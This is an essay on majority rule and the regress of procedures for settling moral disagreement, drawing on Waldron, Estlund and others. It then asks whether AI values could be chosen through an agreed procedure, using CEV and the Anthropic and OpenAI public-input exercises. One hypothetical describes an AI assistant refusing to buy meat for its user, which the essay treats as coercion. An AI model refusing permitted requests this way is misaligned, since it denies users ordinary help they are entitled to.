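Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* makes the best-known recent case for settling moral disputes by majority vote. He starts from what he calls the "circumstances of politics", which are that people disagree about what justice requires but still need a common decision. *Defending the Majoritarian Case Against Judicial Review* (Verdin 2012) quotes Waldron's example of the law of rape. People disagree about the age of consent and about what counts as consent, but they would each rather have a law they disagree with than no law of rape at all.

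People in this position can't choose a procedure by its results. A libertarian would want one that tends to produce free-market laws, and a social democrat would want one that tends to produce egalitarian laws. As Waldron argues in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, a chapter of the book, they could agree on a procedure this way only if they already agreed on the results.

Waldron looks instead for a justification that can be given to the person who loses. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron 2006), he imagines a citizen who objects to a law and asks why these few hundred legislators should decide, and why the votes of those who agree with her didn't count for more. The answers are that she had an equal vote in choosing the legislators, and that extra weight for her side would mean less for everyone else. Majority voting gives each opinion as much weight as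 it can have while all opinions count equally. She may still think the law unjust, but she can accept that the legislature treated her as an equal.

Waldron accepts that people in an overcrowded lifeboat shouldn't decide by majority vote who goes overboard. But if one passenger suggests drawing straws and another suggests that the oldest should go, he thinks a majority vote is a fair way to choose between the two rules. This is doubtful, because everyone can see who is oldest. All the other passengers are safer under the second rule, so a vote for it is nearly the same as a vote to throw that person out. Voting on the rule instead of the person helps the oldest passenger only if the others are willing to set their own interests aside.

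### Can the regress stop?

In *Waldron on law and disagreement*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2000) objected that if people reasonably disagree about everything, they also reasonably disagree about Waldron's account of legitimacy. If every dispute needs a higher procedure to resolve it, he wrote, "we will be unable to stop the regress of procedures." Waldron could reply that some of this disagreement is unreasonable. But then some disagreement about justice might be unreasonable too, and Waldron would lose his main objection to building a theory of justice into the constitution.

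Waldron answered that Christiano had not shown the regress to be vicious. A regress is vicious if the first step can't work until all the later ones are complete. If a vote binds people only when an earlier fair procedure has authorized it, no vote has ever bound anyone, because no procedure authorized the first one. But if people can vote now and argue later about what justifies voting, the unanswered questions don't prevent a vote from binding them.

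This answer explains how people can act together more successfully than it explains why their procedure is legitimate. People can hold a vote without agreeing on why it is fair. But Waldron also says that people who disagree about rights "need to share a theory of legitimacy" for the procedure that settles their disagreement. If they must share a theory and they disagree about which one, the regress prevents the procedure from settling their disagreement legitimately, which is what he wants it to do.

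Some philosophers conclude that since people have to take a disputed position somewhere, they may as well take one on the original question and skip the procedure. Waldron replies that fairness, voice and participation are reasons that arise only when people ask how to decide, and that disagreement about these reasons doesn't justify ignoring them. He is right that they are additional reasons. A Yes voter in Ireland who cares about them has some reason to accept a No victory, which she wouldn't have if she thought only about abortion. But this doesn't show that people agree more about these reasons than about abortion.

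Waldron also replies that when a country uses majority voting to decide whether to keep majority voting, it is merely using the rule, not privileging it, because people need some procedure and "this is the one we are stuck with for the time being." This distinction describes people's intentions well, but using a rule can have the same effect as privileging it. In the 19-member council, each of the three voting rules won the vote held under it, so using a rule was enough to make it win.

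His most convincing reply is that voting on a democratic right isn't always circular. Suppose all adults can vote, and a majority decides to take the vote away from prisoners. People who think prisoners must have the vote can object to every later election, but not to the legitimacy of this decision, because the prisoners took part in it.

The reply fails when the people in question don't yet have the right. Waldron agrees that a majority of men has no moral right to decide for everyone whether women may vote. By the same standard, a vote by men in favor of women's suffrage is also defective. It doesn't follow that a king or a court may decide instead, since women didn't choose them either. He calls this situation a "legitimacy-free zone", in which people can only hope that a legitimate system somehow emerges. An Irish No voter who thinks the unborn are full members of the community might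 see any vote on abortion the same way, except that nobody can ever give the unborn a vote.

### How much disagreement is reasonable?

The philosopher David Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, thinks the trouble goes deeper than the regress. He argues that Waldron is committed to three claims that can't all be true:

- Political power is legitimate only if it has a basis that is beyond reasonable objection.
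- Every view about justice, fairness or legitimacy is open to reasonable objection.
- A fair majority vote, after deliberation, can make a law legitimate.

The first two together imply that no government is legitimate, which contradicts the third.

Estlund distinguishes reasonable disagreement from "brute" disagreement, the mere fact that people disagree, because some objections don't have to be met, such as those of a citizen who rejects every constitution that doesn't make him king. Surveys and referendums measure brute disagreement. Whether an objection deserves weight is partly a moral question, so even a poll in which 95% of people supported majority rule couldn't show that the other 5% were unreasonable.

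To avoid this problem, Waldron suggested at a conference in 1999 that perhaps people have a duty to obey a law only if someone can justify it to them, but the state may enforce it in either case. Estlund replied that the state could then have enforced the most just laws from the beginning, without a vote. This reply is hard to answer because Waldron's argument for voting depends on the idea that people may not impose their own view of justice on those who reasonably reject it.

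Estlund would give up the second claim. He argues that anyone who believes in legitimate government must treat some objections to its basis as unreasonable, even though they are neither crazy nor vicious. This stops the regress, but someone who can stop it at majority voting by calling the objections unreasonable could also try to stop it at religious freedom, or at the right to life of the unborn. To rule these out, Estlund would have to show that objections to majority voting are weaker than objections to those principles.

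Estlund's argument strengthens Cohen's reply to Hampshire, which was that people who can agree on democratic procedure can also agree on some substantive values. Disagreement deep enough to rule out any shared value would also rule out agreement on majority voting, so people who do agree on majority voting may be able to agree on more. They could still agree on one and not the other, but a philosopher who claims this needs to give a reason beyond the fact that people disagree.

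### Why not toss a coin?

A coin toss treats everyone equally, as voting does. Estlund argues that if fairness to each person were all that made a decision legitimate, a legislature could toss a coin instead of voting, and hardly anyone would accept that. So a purely procedural standard doesn't explain why voting is better than tossing a coin.

Waldron's partial answer was that majority voting gives each person a greater chance of determining the result than a lottery in which someone draws one ballot at random and adopts that person's view. Estlund confirmed the mathematics. With an odd number of people, *n*, your vote is decisive if the other *n* − 1 split evenly. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of this is the number of ways to pick half of them, divided by 2 to the power *n* − 1. His formula gives the following chances for groups of three sizes.

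| People | Chance of casting the deciding vote | Chance that the lottery picks you |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 20% |
| 101 | 8% | 1% |

Nobody has any chance of being decisive in a coin toss. But Estlund asks why this chance should matter, since a coin toss disrespects no one. The table also shows that the chance of being decisive is greatest in very small groups, whereas Waldron admires large and varied assemblies.

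A simpler reason to vote rather than toss a coin is that people who are equally likely to be on either side get their way more often. But this reason isn't about fairness, and it doesn't apply to everyone. A religious minority that disagrees with the majority on every question would lose every vote but win half of the coin tosses, so its members might reasonably think the coin is fairer.

Estlund thinks people reject a coin flip because it takes no account of reasons. In his view, when many different people discuss a question and then vote, they have some tendency to find the right answer. He thinks someone can believe this without knowing the right answer, just as scientists can trust a method without another way to check its results. On this account, a vote on a moral question is what Rawls called imperfect procedural justice.

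In *Five to Four* (2014), an essay on why courts decide by majority, Waldron discusses a mathematical version of this idea from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French theorist. If three judges each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. But the losing side may not accept that each judge is right 60% of the time. Waldron writes that the liberals he knows think at least four Supreme Court justices will reliably get important cases wrong, while the conservatives he knows think the same of at least four others. If each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35.2% of the time by the same calculation, worse than a coin flip. So Estlund's argument gives a loser a reason to accept the result only if she trusts the voters' judgment on the question, and in a moral dispute she may not.

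### Hearing the other side

Stuart Hampshire's *Justice Is Conflict* (2000) offers a different place to end the chain of justification. Hampshire thought that people would always have many incompatible conceptions of the good, and that conflict between these conceptions was normal. But he thought they all shared one procedural principle, the old legal maxim "hear the other side". His reason was partly psychological. A person weighs the considerations for and against a difficult decision much as a court hears two parties, so everyone already knows this way of deciding from their own thinking.

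Unlike equal treatment, Hampshire's principle rules out tossing a coin, because a coin toss gives nobody a hearing. It also fits the evidence that people in different cultures value having a say. But a king who listens to every petitioner satisfies it, and so do a jury, a council of elders and a legislature that votes after a debate. Like the common law's hearing rule, the principle also leaves open who should get a hearing and how full the hearing must be.

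Hampshire accepted that the institutions for hearing both sides vary with a society's history. That makes his view more plausible, but it means that local custom, not the shared principle, mostly determines which rule people follow. Someone who rejects the custom can't appeal to the principle to replace it, unless the custom silences one side altogether. People may also weigh both sides in their own minds without thinking that they owe an opponent a hearing.

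### Rules that survive their own vote

Economists have asked the narrower question of whether a rule would survive if people used it to vote on replacing it. California's requirement that school bonds win two-thirds of the vote would have survived that test in 2000, but voters could change it by a simple majority. They lowered it to 55% that year through Proposition 39, which won 53.4% of the vote, less than either the old threshold or the new one.

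Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, use this example to explain what they call self-stability. In their model, a rule is the number of votes needed to change the existing policy. A rule is self-stable if, when it is used to vote on its own replacement, no alternative rule gets enough votes to replace it. This test is easier than the one Koray used when he found that only a dictatorship always chooses itself, because a self-stable rule is already in force and only has to avoid losing to each rival one-on-one, rather than beat all of them at once.

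The voters in the model know how likely they are to favor future changes, but not which changes will come up. This uncertainty is essential because if everyone already knew their side in the next vote, they would split the same way in a vote on the rule. Supporters of the change would either have enough votes to pass it without a new rule, or too few to pass either the change or a new rule.

In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three of five voters each favor any given change with probability 1/2, the fourth with probability 3/8, and the fifth, the most conservative, with probability 3/16. We can use these probabilities to calculate how often each voter would get her way under each rule.

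| Votes needed for a change | Each of the first three | Fourth voter | Fifth voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 43.8% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 67.8% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| 4 | 57.0% | 68.4% | 82.4% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 63.4% | 82.1% |

No rule in this society is self-stable. If a change takes three votes, the first three voters can lower the threshold to two, which they slightly prefer. Once a change takes only two votes, the fourth and fifth voters can restore the threshold of three, so the group could go back and forth indefinitely. The other rules don't last either, because everyone prefers two votes to one and four votes to five, and four of the five voters prefer three votes to four.

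A second threshold ends the cycle. Suppose ordinary changes take three votes, but changing that rule takes four. The first three voters still want to lower the threshold, but they are one vote short, and only the fifth voter wants to raise it. Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule is always self-stable if amending it requires unanimity. Majority rule gives the voters their way more often in total than any other threshold, so a change that helps one voter must hurt another, who will veto it.

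A threshold below unanimity is often enough to protect majority rule, but not when voters are split too unevenly. In another example, 11 of 16 voters are almost certain to favor any change and five are almost certain to oppose it. The 11 want to make changes easier, and they have more than the two-thirds needed to amend majority rule.

A constitution can be stable without being fair, and Barbera and Jackson say that they aren't trying to identify better constitutions. A high threshold for amendment protects whatever rule came first, including one that a small group chose for its own benefit. Their model also takes the list of voters as given, so it doesn't cover women who want to join an all-male electorate. And it assumes that people obey the amendment rule, which Speaker Reed didn't do in 1890.

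### How the regress ends in practice

Real societies eventually stop choosing procedures for choosing procedures, often because of custom. *Five to Four* cites the legal scholar Akhil Amar, who found that the United States Supreme Court had decided by majority from its first day, apparently without much thought. Custom has some value because it lets people know in advance which procedure a court or council will use. But that predictability doesn't make a custom fair, since a custom of letting only men vote is just as predictable.

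The status quo can also end the argument, because the existing procedure stays in place while people discuss replacing it. Someone has to make decisions in the meantime, which is a reason to put up with the procedure for now. It is a weaker reason to keep it for decades, especially when those who benefit from it can prolong the discussion. People may also stop arguing because they are exhausted. This can be sensible when further argument would take more effort than it is worth, but it similarly can let the side that can argue longest win even if it is wrong.

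Power ends many disputes too. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whom Waldron quotes, described voting as "flexing muscles", because the count shows the losers how many people they would have to fight. This may explain why losers obey, but it doesn't show that they ought to. By the same reasoning, the majority should give in if the smaller side had better weapons.

A shared need to act comes closest to justifying a procedure. Suppose a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the theatre and the other a concert. If each would rather go to the other's choice than go out alone, both have a reason to accept some way of deciding, even if they disagree about why it is fair. Waldron thinks politics is often like this. Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, argues that the need for common action is more fundamental to Waldron's theory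 than disagreement. He adds that choosing at random, though not unfair, isn't a way of acting together. This may be another reason people reject coin tosses.

The need to act together varies with the person and the issue. *Disagreement and Response* (Waldron 2006) gives the example of John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery in the 1850s. Brown might have cooperated with his fellow citizens on many things, but on slavery he preferred acting alone to accepting the result of politics. Other opponents of slavery complied with a settlement they hated. Brown's choice wasn't irrational, and since enslaved people had no vote, it is hard to see what procedural reason anyone could have given him to comply.

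Even where everyone needs to act together, that need justifies only having some procedure, and a monarchy could meet it. In *Turtles all the way down*, the political theorist Richard Bellamy (2016) adds a requirement from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A government must first provide stable authority, but in a way that recognizes that people disagree instead of merely coercing them. Bellamy thinks elections and parliamentary debate have advantages over courts by this standard. The requirement rules out simple domination, but defenders of strong courts could accept it and say that a court hearing recognizes disagreement too.

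### Agreeing about the disagreement

In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), the political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer described a position between full consensus and mere disagreement. They called it meta-consensus, or agreement about the terms of a dispute rather than its answer, and distinguished three kinds. People can accept that the other side's values are legitimate, accept that its factual beliefs are credible, or agree on which options to choose from and how those options are structured.

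In a dispute about abortion law, both sides could accept that protecting unborn life and letting women control their own bodies are values that deserve weight, and could find each other's predictions about a ban's effects believable. They could also see the options as points on a line, from a complete ban through various time limits to no limit. Someone who most wants a limit of 12 weeks would then prefer 16 weeks to 24. If everyone's preferences fit the line like this, majority voting can't go round in the circles that worried Riker, because the middle voter's first choice beats every other option.

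But agreement on the structure doesn't settle which rule to use. Preferences in the 19-member council fit a line, with C between A and B, but three common rules chose three different policies. The first kind of meta-consensus may do more to stop the regress, since someone who thinks her opponents have a legitimate concern has a reason to accept their victory. It is also partly an agreement on values, which Cohen would expect any useful agreement on procedures to include. It is hardest for people with strong moral convictions, who may see the other side's position as a wrong to prevent rather than a value to weigh.

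## Can the choice of an AI's values be moved to an agreed procedure?

Companies that build AI systems face the same disagreements. When someone asks a chatbot about abortion, it can take a position, list the arguments on each side or decline to answer, and each of these will seem wrong to somebody. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act on suitable goals or values, so somebody has to decide which values are suitable. Several writers hope to avoid a fight over values by getting people to agree on a procedure for choosing them.

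### What people would want if they knew more

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that helping Fred means giving him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to help humanity in a similar way. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

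The first step is an idealization procedure, a specified way of improving people's views before acting on them. The second is a rule for combining the improved views. Yudkowsky wanted this rule to consider how strong and clear people's preferences were, instead of taking a majority vote, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should shut down safely.

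One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give people no reason to fight over whose values the AI would start with. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, compares such a fight to a disagreement between two scientists about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program a preferred figure into an AI, but both might let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. Arbital adds that they will accept this more easily before the AI has produced an answer.

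But the scientists already agree on what counts as evidence. A Catholic and an atheist may disagree about abortion partly because they disagree about whether revelation is a source of knowledge. Each may expect the other to change their mind about religion if better informed. Both could then accept the procedure because each expects it to favor their own view, but one of them would be disappointed by the result.

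Arbital also has a bargaining argument. If Alice wants the AI to follow her own idealized wishes and Bob wants it to follow his, neither can give Carol a good reason to take their side, so including everyone is the obvious compromise. This is persuasive as long as Alice needs Carol's support, but she may not need it if she controls the only superintelligence.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

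Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not persuade everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful AI would impose one group's values on the rest. He thinks designers should instead look for principles that people widely regard as fair, and he considers three ways to find them.

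One is to look for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons. Human rights are his main candidate, although he notes that people agree more widely about rights against violence than about rights to goods and services. He also describes a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but disagreement about what the principles meant and how to apply them. For instance, "fairness" could cover only how a system treats people, or it could also cover who benefits from it. Prothro and Grigg found the same gap between principle and application among voters.

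A second way is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Gabriel expects them to want safe AI and perhaps AI that most benefits the worst off. Weidinger and colleagues later found some support for the latter preference in their tree-harvesting game. The third way is to let people discuss and vote on principles. Gabriel acknowledges that this raises questions about how to vote and whom to represent, and with them "the prospect of regress".

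He also wants the process to cope with widespread moral error, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices. This is sensible, but it limits how far the procedure can replace a debate about values, because people need some idea of what the moral errors are to judge whether a process corrects them. In Rawls's terms, the process is therefore a case of imperfect procedural justice, and people with different values will disagree about how well it works.

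In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling treat alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They reject the view that an AI should simply do what its user intends, and the view that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think both are incomplete because they ignore the need to justify an AI's behavior to everyone it affects. For example, an AI that a landlord uses to choose between tenants could be helpful to the landlord and honest with everyone, but that wouldn't settle what it owes the applicants. Gabriel and Keeling would settle this with principles that come from a fair process. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes a similar view and adds that the principles may vary with local customs and the task.

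Gabriel (2020) acknowledges that the political theories he draws on start from the conviction that people are free and equal. That conviction is a substantive value, so a procedure based on it won't appeal to someone who thinks that landlords matter more than tenants, or believers more than unbelievers.

### Who counts, and how?

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers who want an AI to follow society's combined views must first decide whose views count, how to measure those views and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to society's combined views, because the designers must make them before they can find out what those views are.

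Yudkowsky's proposal counts only humans alive when the AI starts work, so it leaves out animals and future people. An Irish No voter would say it also leaves out the unborn. Arbital replies that a vegan needn't seize control of the process to protect animals, because most people would gain little from cruelty and a small group strongly opposed to it could prevent it. But this protects animals only if enough people care about them. It also wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks an animal or an unborn child has a claim of its own.

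The method used to record people's views can change what gets counted. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project in which 30 community organizations helped train an AI to generate images of inclusive public spaces. Participants reduced 634 concepts to six criteria, such as safety and comfort, and the project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. To train the AI, the researchers used majority votes to turn these judgments into a single preference for one image over another. People preferred the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but many comparisons were still neutral. Mushkani points out that "neutral" might mean that someone saw a trade-off, had too little information or disagreed with the others, and that a forced choice between two images would hide which of these it meant.

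The method of combining views can matter even more. Arbital discusses a proposal in which representatives of different views bargain over what the AI should do, and if they fail, a random person becomes dictator. Suppose 99% of people would use that power to create a good world, worth 1 point to everyone else, while 1% would create a terrible one, worth −100. The expected result of failed bargaining is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. This is slightly worse for ordinary people than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand almost everything in return for not carrying out their plans. Arbital concludes that this bargaining power is reason enough to reject the rule, even though it looks fair because everyone has an equal chance of becoming dictator.

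Baum's objection is a good reply to the claim that a procedure would let designers stay neutral, but it is less damaging to the weaker claim that a procedure is fairer than letting designers choose the values themselves. Baum accepts that other approaches face similar questions, since a designer who programs in a moral theory must also decide whether future generations count. Countries also had to decide who could vote before anyone voted, and many later corrected that decision. Whether later correction would work for AI depends on whether the first decision leaves those it excludes a way to object.

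### Which improved self?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a separate problem in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). There are many ways to make a person better informed and more reflective, and they may lead to different values. There seems to be no neutral standard for choosing among these ways.

A woman who opposes assisted dying for religious reasons might come to support it after ten years of caring for dying patients. Ten years of studying her faith could strengthen her opposition, and ten years of debating strangers might leave her unsure. All three would give her more knowledge and more time to think. Asking her to choose among them doesn't help much, because her choice could depend on which experience she'd already had.

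Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. Under his definition, the AI should extrapolate people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated", so people would have to endorse the method on reflection. This rules out any method that would lead people to reject it, but more than one method could pass, as with the town council's three voting rules. The woman who had studied her faith might recommend study, while the woman who had worked in a hospital might recommend hospital work.

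A better reply is that the AI could act only where all reasonable methods agree. Yudkowsky's proposal already leaves options open where the extrapolations diverge, and it is hard to imagine a sensible method by which most people would come to want humanity's extinction. So the procedure could still prevent a disaster even if Carlsmith is right. But it would do little to settle disputes such as the one over assisted dying, and leaving them alone isn't neutral. If the law already allows assisted dying, its opponents lose when the AI does nothing. Yudkowsky's rule that preventing something requires less agreement than doing it also favors the status quo, as a supermajority requirement does.

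"Reasonable" also has to exclude some methods, such as ten years of propaganda. Arbital concedes that even terms such as "know more" seem value-laden. People who disagree about whether a religious education is knowledge or propaganda will therefore disagree about which methods' results have to agree.

### Can a vote justify imposing values?

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025) ask what a democratic procedure would add. If we knew for certain which values were right, we could justify an AI's behavior by showing that it followed them. Because we aren't certain, there is what they call a justificatory gap, which supporters of democratic alignment hope to fill by giving everyone affected a say.

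They see coercion as the main danger. They imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user. If she can easily use a different assistant or go to the shop herself, nobody has coerced her. But if everyone has to shop through that assistant, the people who chose its values have restricted what she can eat and owe her a justification.

Steingrüber and Baum identify two problems with using a vote to justify an AI's values to someone affected by the AI. First, any democratic procedure assumes some values, such as equality or open discussion, which that person might reasonably reject, so the procedure itself would need to be justified first. Second, if everyone affected must agree, they may agree on too little to guide an AI. Adding more principles to make the result useful would again coerce the people who don't accept them.

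The first problem is an instance of the general regress. Waldron's answer would let people start using a procedure, but the meat eater could still ask why the vote binds her. The second problem is less serious if agreement doesn't have to be unanimous, but then those who disagree most need a justification.

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest using existing legal procedures instead of inventing a new parliament for AI. Many people already accept the rules of legislatures and courts as legitimate, so designers could build AI systems to follow the law much as people must. But an AI's developer, servers and users may be in different countries, which raises the question of whose law it should follow. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide. They call following the law a lower bound because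 it can't settle everything an AI should do.

Experts could also try to fill the gap without a vote. Steingrüber and Baum describe a method that gives each moral theory a probability and chooses the action with the best expected result across all of them. But Gabriel points out about a related method that people who give the theories different probabilities would also have to be persuaded. Steingrüber and Baum favor a mixture of expert judgment and public input, with safeguards against any one AI becoming unavoidable.

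Letting people choose among differently aligned AIs would help the meat eater a great deal, but it would do less for someone who objects to what other people's AIs do. A person who thinks abortion is killing would still object to other people's assistants helping to arrange one, even if her own refused.

Some researchers also disagree about what today's methods are for. In work summarized in MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that the leading ways to align AI, including training on human ratings and training on a written list of principles (constitutional AI), lack political legitimacy when people reasonably disagree about morality. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting values into an AI, whoever chose them. A dictator or a citizens' assembly could write the list. That distinction is right, but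 it means a company can't claim a democratic mandate just because it trained its model on thousands of people's ratings.

### A fair process with a bad result

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that much could still go wrong even if people agreed on a fair procedure and used it. The procedure would deal with conflicts between people, but developers would still have to turn the chosen goal into something a computer can measure, and the public would have to be able to check what the system does.

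His example of predictive policing shows how a fair vote can fail to give people what they voted for. Residents of a city could vote, by a procedure they all accept, to use an AI to reduce crime. Nobody can measure future crime, so developers train the system on past arrests, which largely record where the police have already been. The system then sends more police to the same neighborhoods, they make more arrests there, and the new data seems to confirm the system's predictions.

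Gabriel and Keeling could accept all of this, since a fair election doesn't guarantee that officials carry out its result either. LaCroix himself thinks fair procedures can reduce conflict over who has authority. But he wants audits and ways for affected people to challenge a system, so the city would have to agree on who audits the AI as well as what it is for. He also expects agreement to become harder as AI systems become more general, because more people with different interests will depend on the same system.

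Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, worry more that a legitimate process will choose bad values. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, and that 67 countries criminalize consensual gay sex. A negotiation among people who hold such views might endorse them. Kazeev and Phan would therefore make four minimum requirements non-negotiable: an AI should be competent, factually accurate, honest and lawful. People could adapt it to their own values only if it still met these requirements.

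A defender of fair process could respond that a process isn't fair if it ignores the people it harms, so children and gay people would have a claim to protection. But Cohen's objection to protective procedures applies here too, and a procedure would probably have to rely on a substantive value to rule out every bad result.

However, the four requirements in Kazeev and Phan's floor wouldn't clearly stop an AI from helping a parent hit a child, which is their own example. Parents may legally hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, and the proposal measures competence by how well the AI serves the user's goal. An honest AI would have to mention the evidence that hitting children harms them, but it might still help a parent who wanted obedience anyway. To rule that out, the designers would need to add a value, such as the child's right not to be hit, and a large minority of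 the world's adults would probably oppose it.

The floor does not remove the need for a procedure either. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the floor, explain it and let communities, researchers and regulators challenge it, so someone has to decide which challenges succeed.

### What AI companies have tried

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They chose about 1,000 participants to resemble the adult American population in age, sex, income and region. The participants used an online platform called Polis to contribute 1,127 statements of principle and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The organizers removed statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or repetitive.

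Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the organizers favored statements that both groups supported. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did. These invented figures, for one group with 80% of the participants and another with 20%, show why multiplying the shares matters.

| Statement | Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Agree overall | Score |
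|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 40% | 84% | 0.38 |
| Second | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

A simple vote count would rank the first statement higher, but the score ranks the second higher. This protects the smaller group, which is a reasonable aim, though a majoritarian could object that it makes some votes count for more. The finished list could also look like a consensus partly because the scoring left out what the groups disagreed about. One statement that didn't make the list would have put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

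The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. Anthropic trained one small model on each list and found that the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias and was about equally capable. The organizers chose the platform, the participants' country and the scoring method. The result was not binding, though Anthropic later drew on the exercise to add a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude models.

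For *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. It then compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The exercise therefore mostly measured agreement with a text OpenAI had already written. The company reported that participants largely agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI, which had also designed the exercise, decided what to change. It revised some passages and declined or postponed other changes, including one that would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences.

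These two exercises rank low on a scale that Aviv Ovadya and colleagues proposed in *Democratic AI Is Possible* (2025). As Mushkani summarizes it, the scale separates processes that only advise the authority from those that can bind it, start a decision or control the rules of the process. The participants in 2023 could vote on whether a chatbot should favor liberty, but they couldn't vote to replace the scoring method, invite people from other countries or make Anthropic use the result.

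Ovadya and colleagues' scale measures who has power, and a process could reach the top of the scale and still choose bad principles. The scale also doesn't determine who should belong to the public that holds the power.

In late 2026, companies still write the documents that govern their AI systems. Kolt and colleagues report that developers typically write the specifications their systems follow, and that decisions about what goes into Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec are often opaque and get too little public input. Companies therefore choose an AI's values through their own internal procedures, which stay in force while others debate what should replace them. The companies also decide when to consult the public.

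### Would people agree on the procedure?

Some of the conditions that help people agree on rules do hold for AI. Nobody knows which moral questions AI systems will face in 20 years, so a person choosing a lasting procedure can't easily design it to favor their own views. Most of what a chatbot does is also far less divisive than abortion. People who disagree about how blunt it should be, or how cautious it should be with medical advice, will win some of these decisions and lose others, and few will have strong moral convictions about them.

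But people can learn how an AI handles today's disputes much sooner than they could learn what a new electoral system will do. Anthropic trained a model on each of its two lists, and anyone could have asked both models about abortion before choosing between the procedures that produced the lists. Such testing helps catch mistakes, but it removes the uncertainty that Buchanan counted on. Arbital describes a similar dilemma for a superintelligence. If the programmers check the results, they may be tempted to reject any they dislike, and if they don't, they could miss a catastrophic error.

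Some groups do not meet the condition that people should change sides from one decision to the next. Ireland has less than 0.1% of the world's population, so in a worldwide vote on an AI's values, Irish citizens could lose whenever they differed from the majority. So could members of any small religion. They might reasonably prefer a rule that gave each country or faith a veto, or no common rule at all.

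People also have less need for a common decision about chatbots than about abortion law, because they can use different chatbots. That makes it easier to live without an agreed procedure, but it also means that people who expect to lose under one have little reason to accept it. A single superintelligence would create a much stronger need to decide together. But far more would depend on the decision, and people fight harder over lasting rules when the stakes are higher.

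Consulting people may make them feel respected, which matters in most cultures psychologists have studied. But in Germann and colleagues' Irish experiment, involving citizens helped people who opposed a decision accept it mainly when the citizens' recommendation was binding. Advisory exercises like Anthropic's and OpenAI's may therefore do little to make people accept an AI's values. Neither company tested this, because nobody had to live under a principle they had voted against.

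A citizens' assembly like British Columbia's or Ontario's would be a better test than either exercise, because its members would have months to learn and argue. Participants in the 2023 experiment mostly clicked "agree" or "disagree" on short statements. An assembly on AI might do well on questions such as when a chatbot should refuse a dangerous request. It would have more trouble with assisted dying, because some members would arrive already knowing which answers they could not accept. Assemblies in different countries might also choose different principles.
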